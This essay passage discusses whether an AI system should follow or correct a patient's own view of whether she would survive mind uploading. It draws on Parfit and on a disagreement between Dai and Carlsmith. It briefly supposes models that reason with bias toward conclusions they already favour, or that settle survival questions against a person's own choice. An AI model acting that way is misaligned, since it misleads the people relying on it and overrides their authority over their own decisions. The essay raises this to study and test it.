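Much of the disagreement is about whether a patient can be wrong about her own survival. If there is a fact about whether she would survive, a system that follows her view could help her do something that kills her because she wrongly expects to survive it, and she would have reason to want a system with a more accurate view. If Parfit is right that the question can be empty, meaning that no further fact would settle it, her own priorities deserve more weight. A developer can't choose between following her view and correcting it on purely practical grounds, because the choice depends partly on which theory of personal identity is right.

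People also disagree about who can safely wait. A rule against irreversible steps does little harm to a healthy person, since she can upload later if philosophers and engineers ever give her good reason to. It exposes a preserved person to whatever risk there is in storage. A dying patient could lose her only chance of decades more life, and she may not accept keeping humanity's options open as a good enough reason.

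Dai and Carlsmith disagree partly about whether AIs will reason well about such questions before people start to rely on them for decisions that nobody checks. Researchers could get some evidence now by giving models good and bad arguments about survival, written by philosophers with different views, and seeing whether the models can tell them apart when the bad ones support a conclusion the models already favour. They could also test whether a model that calls the question unsettled becomes more careful with irreversible steps. This is roughly the self-knowledge that Dai thinks AIs will lack.

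Even if an AI were excellent at philosophy, people would still disagree about who has the authority to decide questions of survival. Suppose it concluded that people survive a destructive scan, and most philosophers came to accept its reasons. The ALS patient might read the argument, find no flaw in it, and still refuse to be scanned. Someone who wanted the question settled so that patients would live could regret that her refusal led to a preventable death. Someone who thinks that people should decide about their own survival would say that she still has the right to refuse, just as she did before the question was answered.
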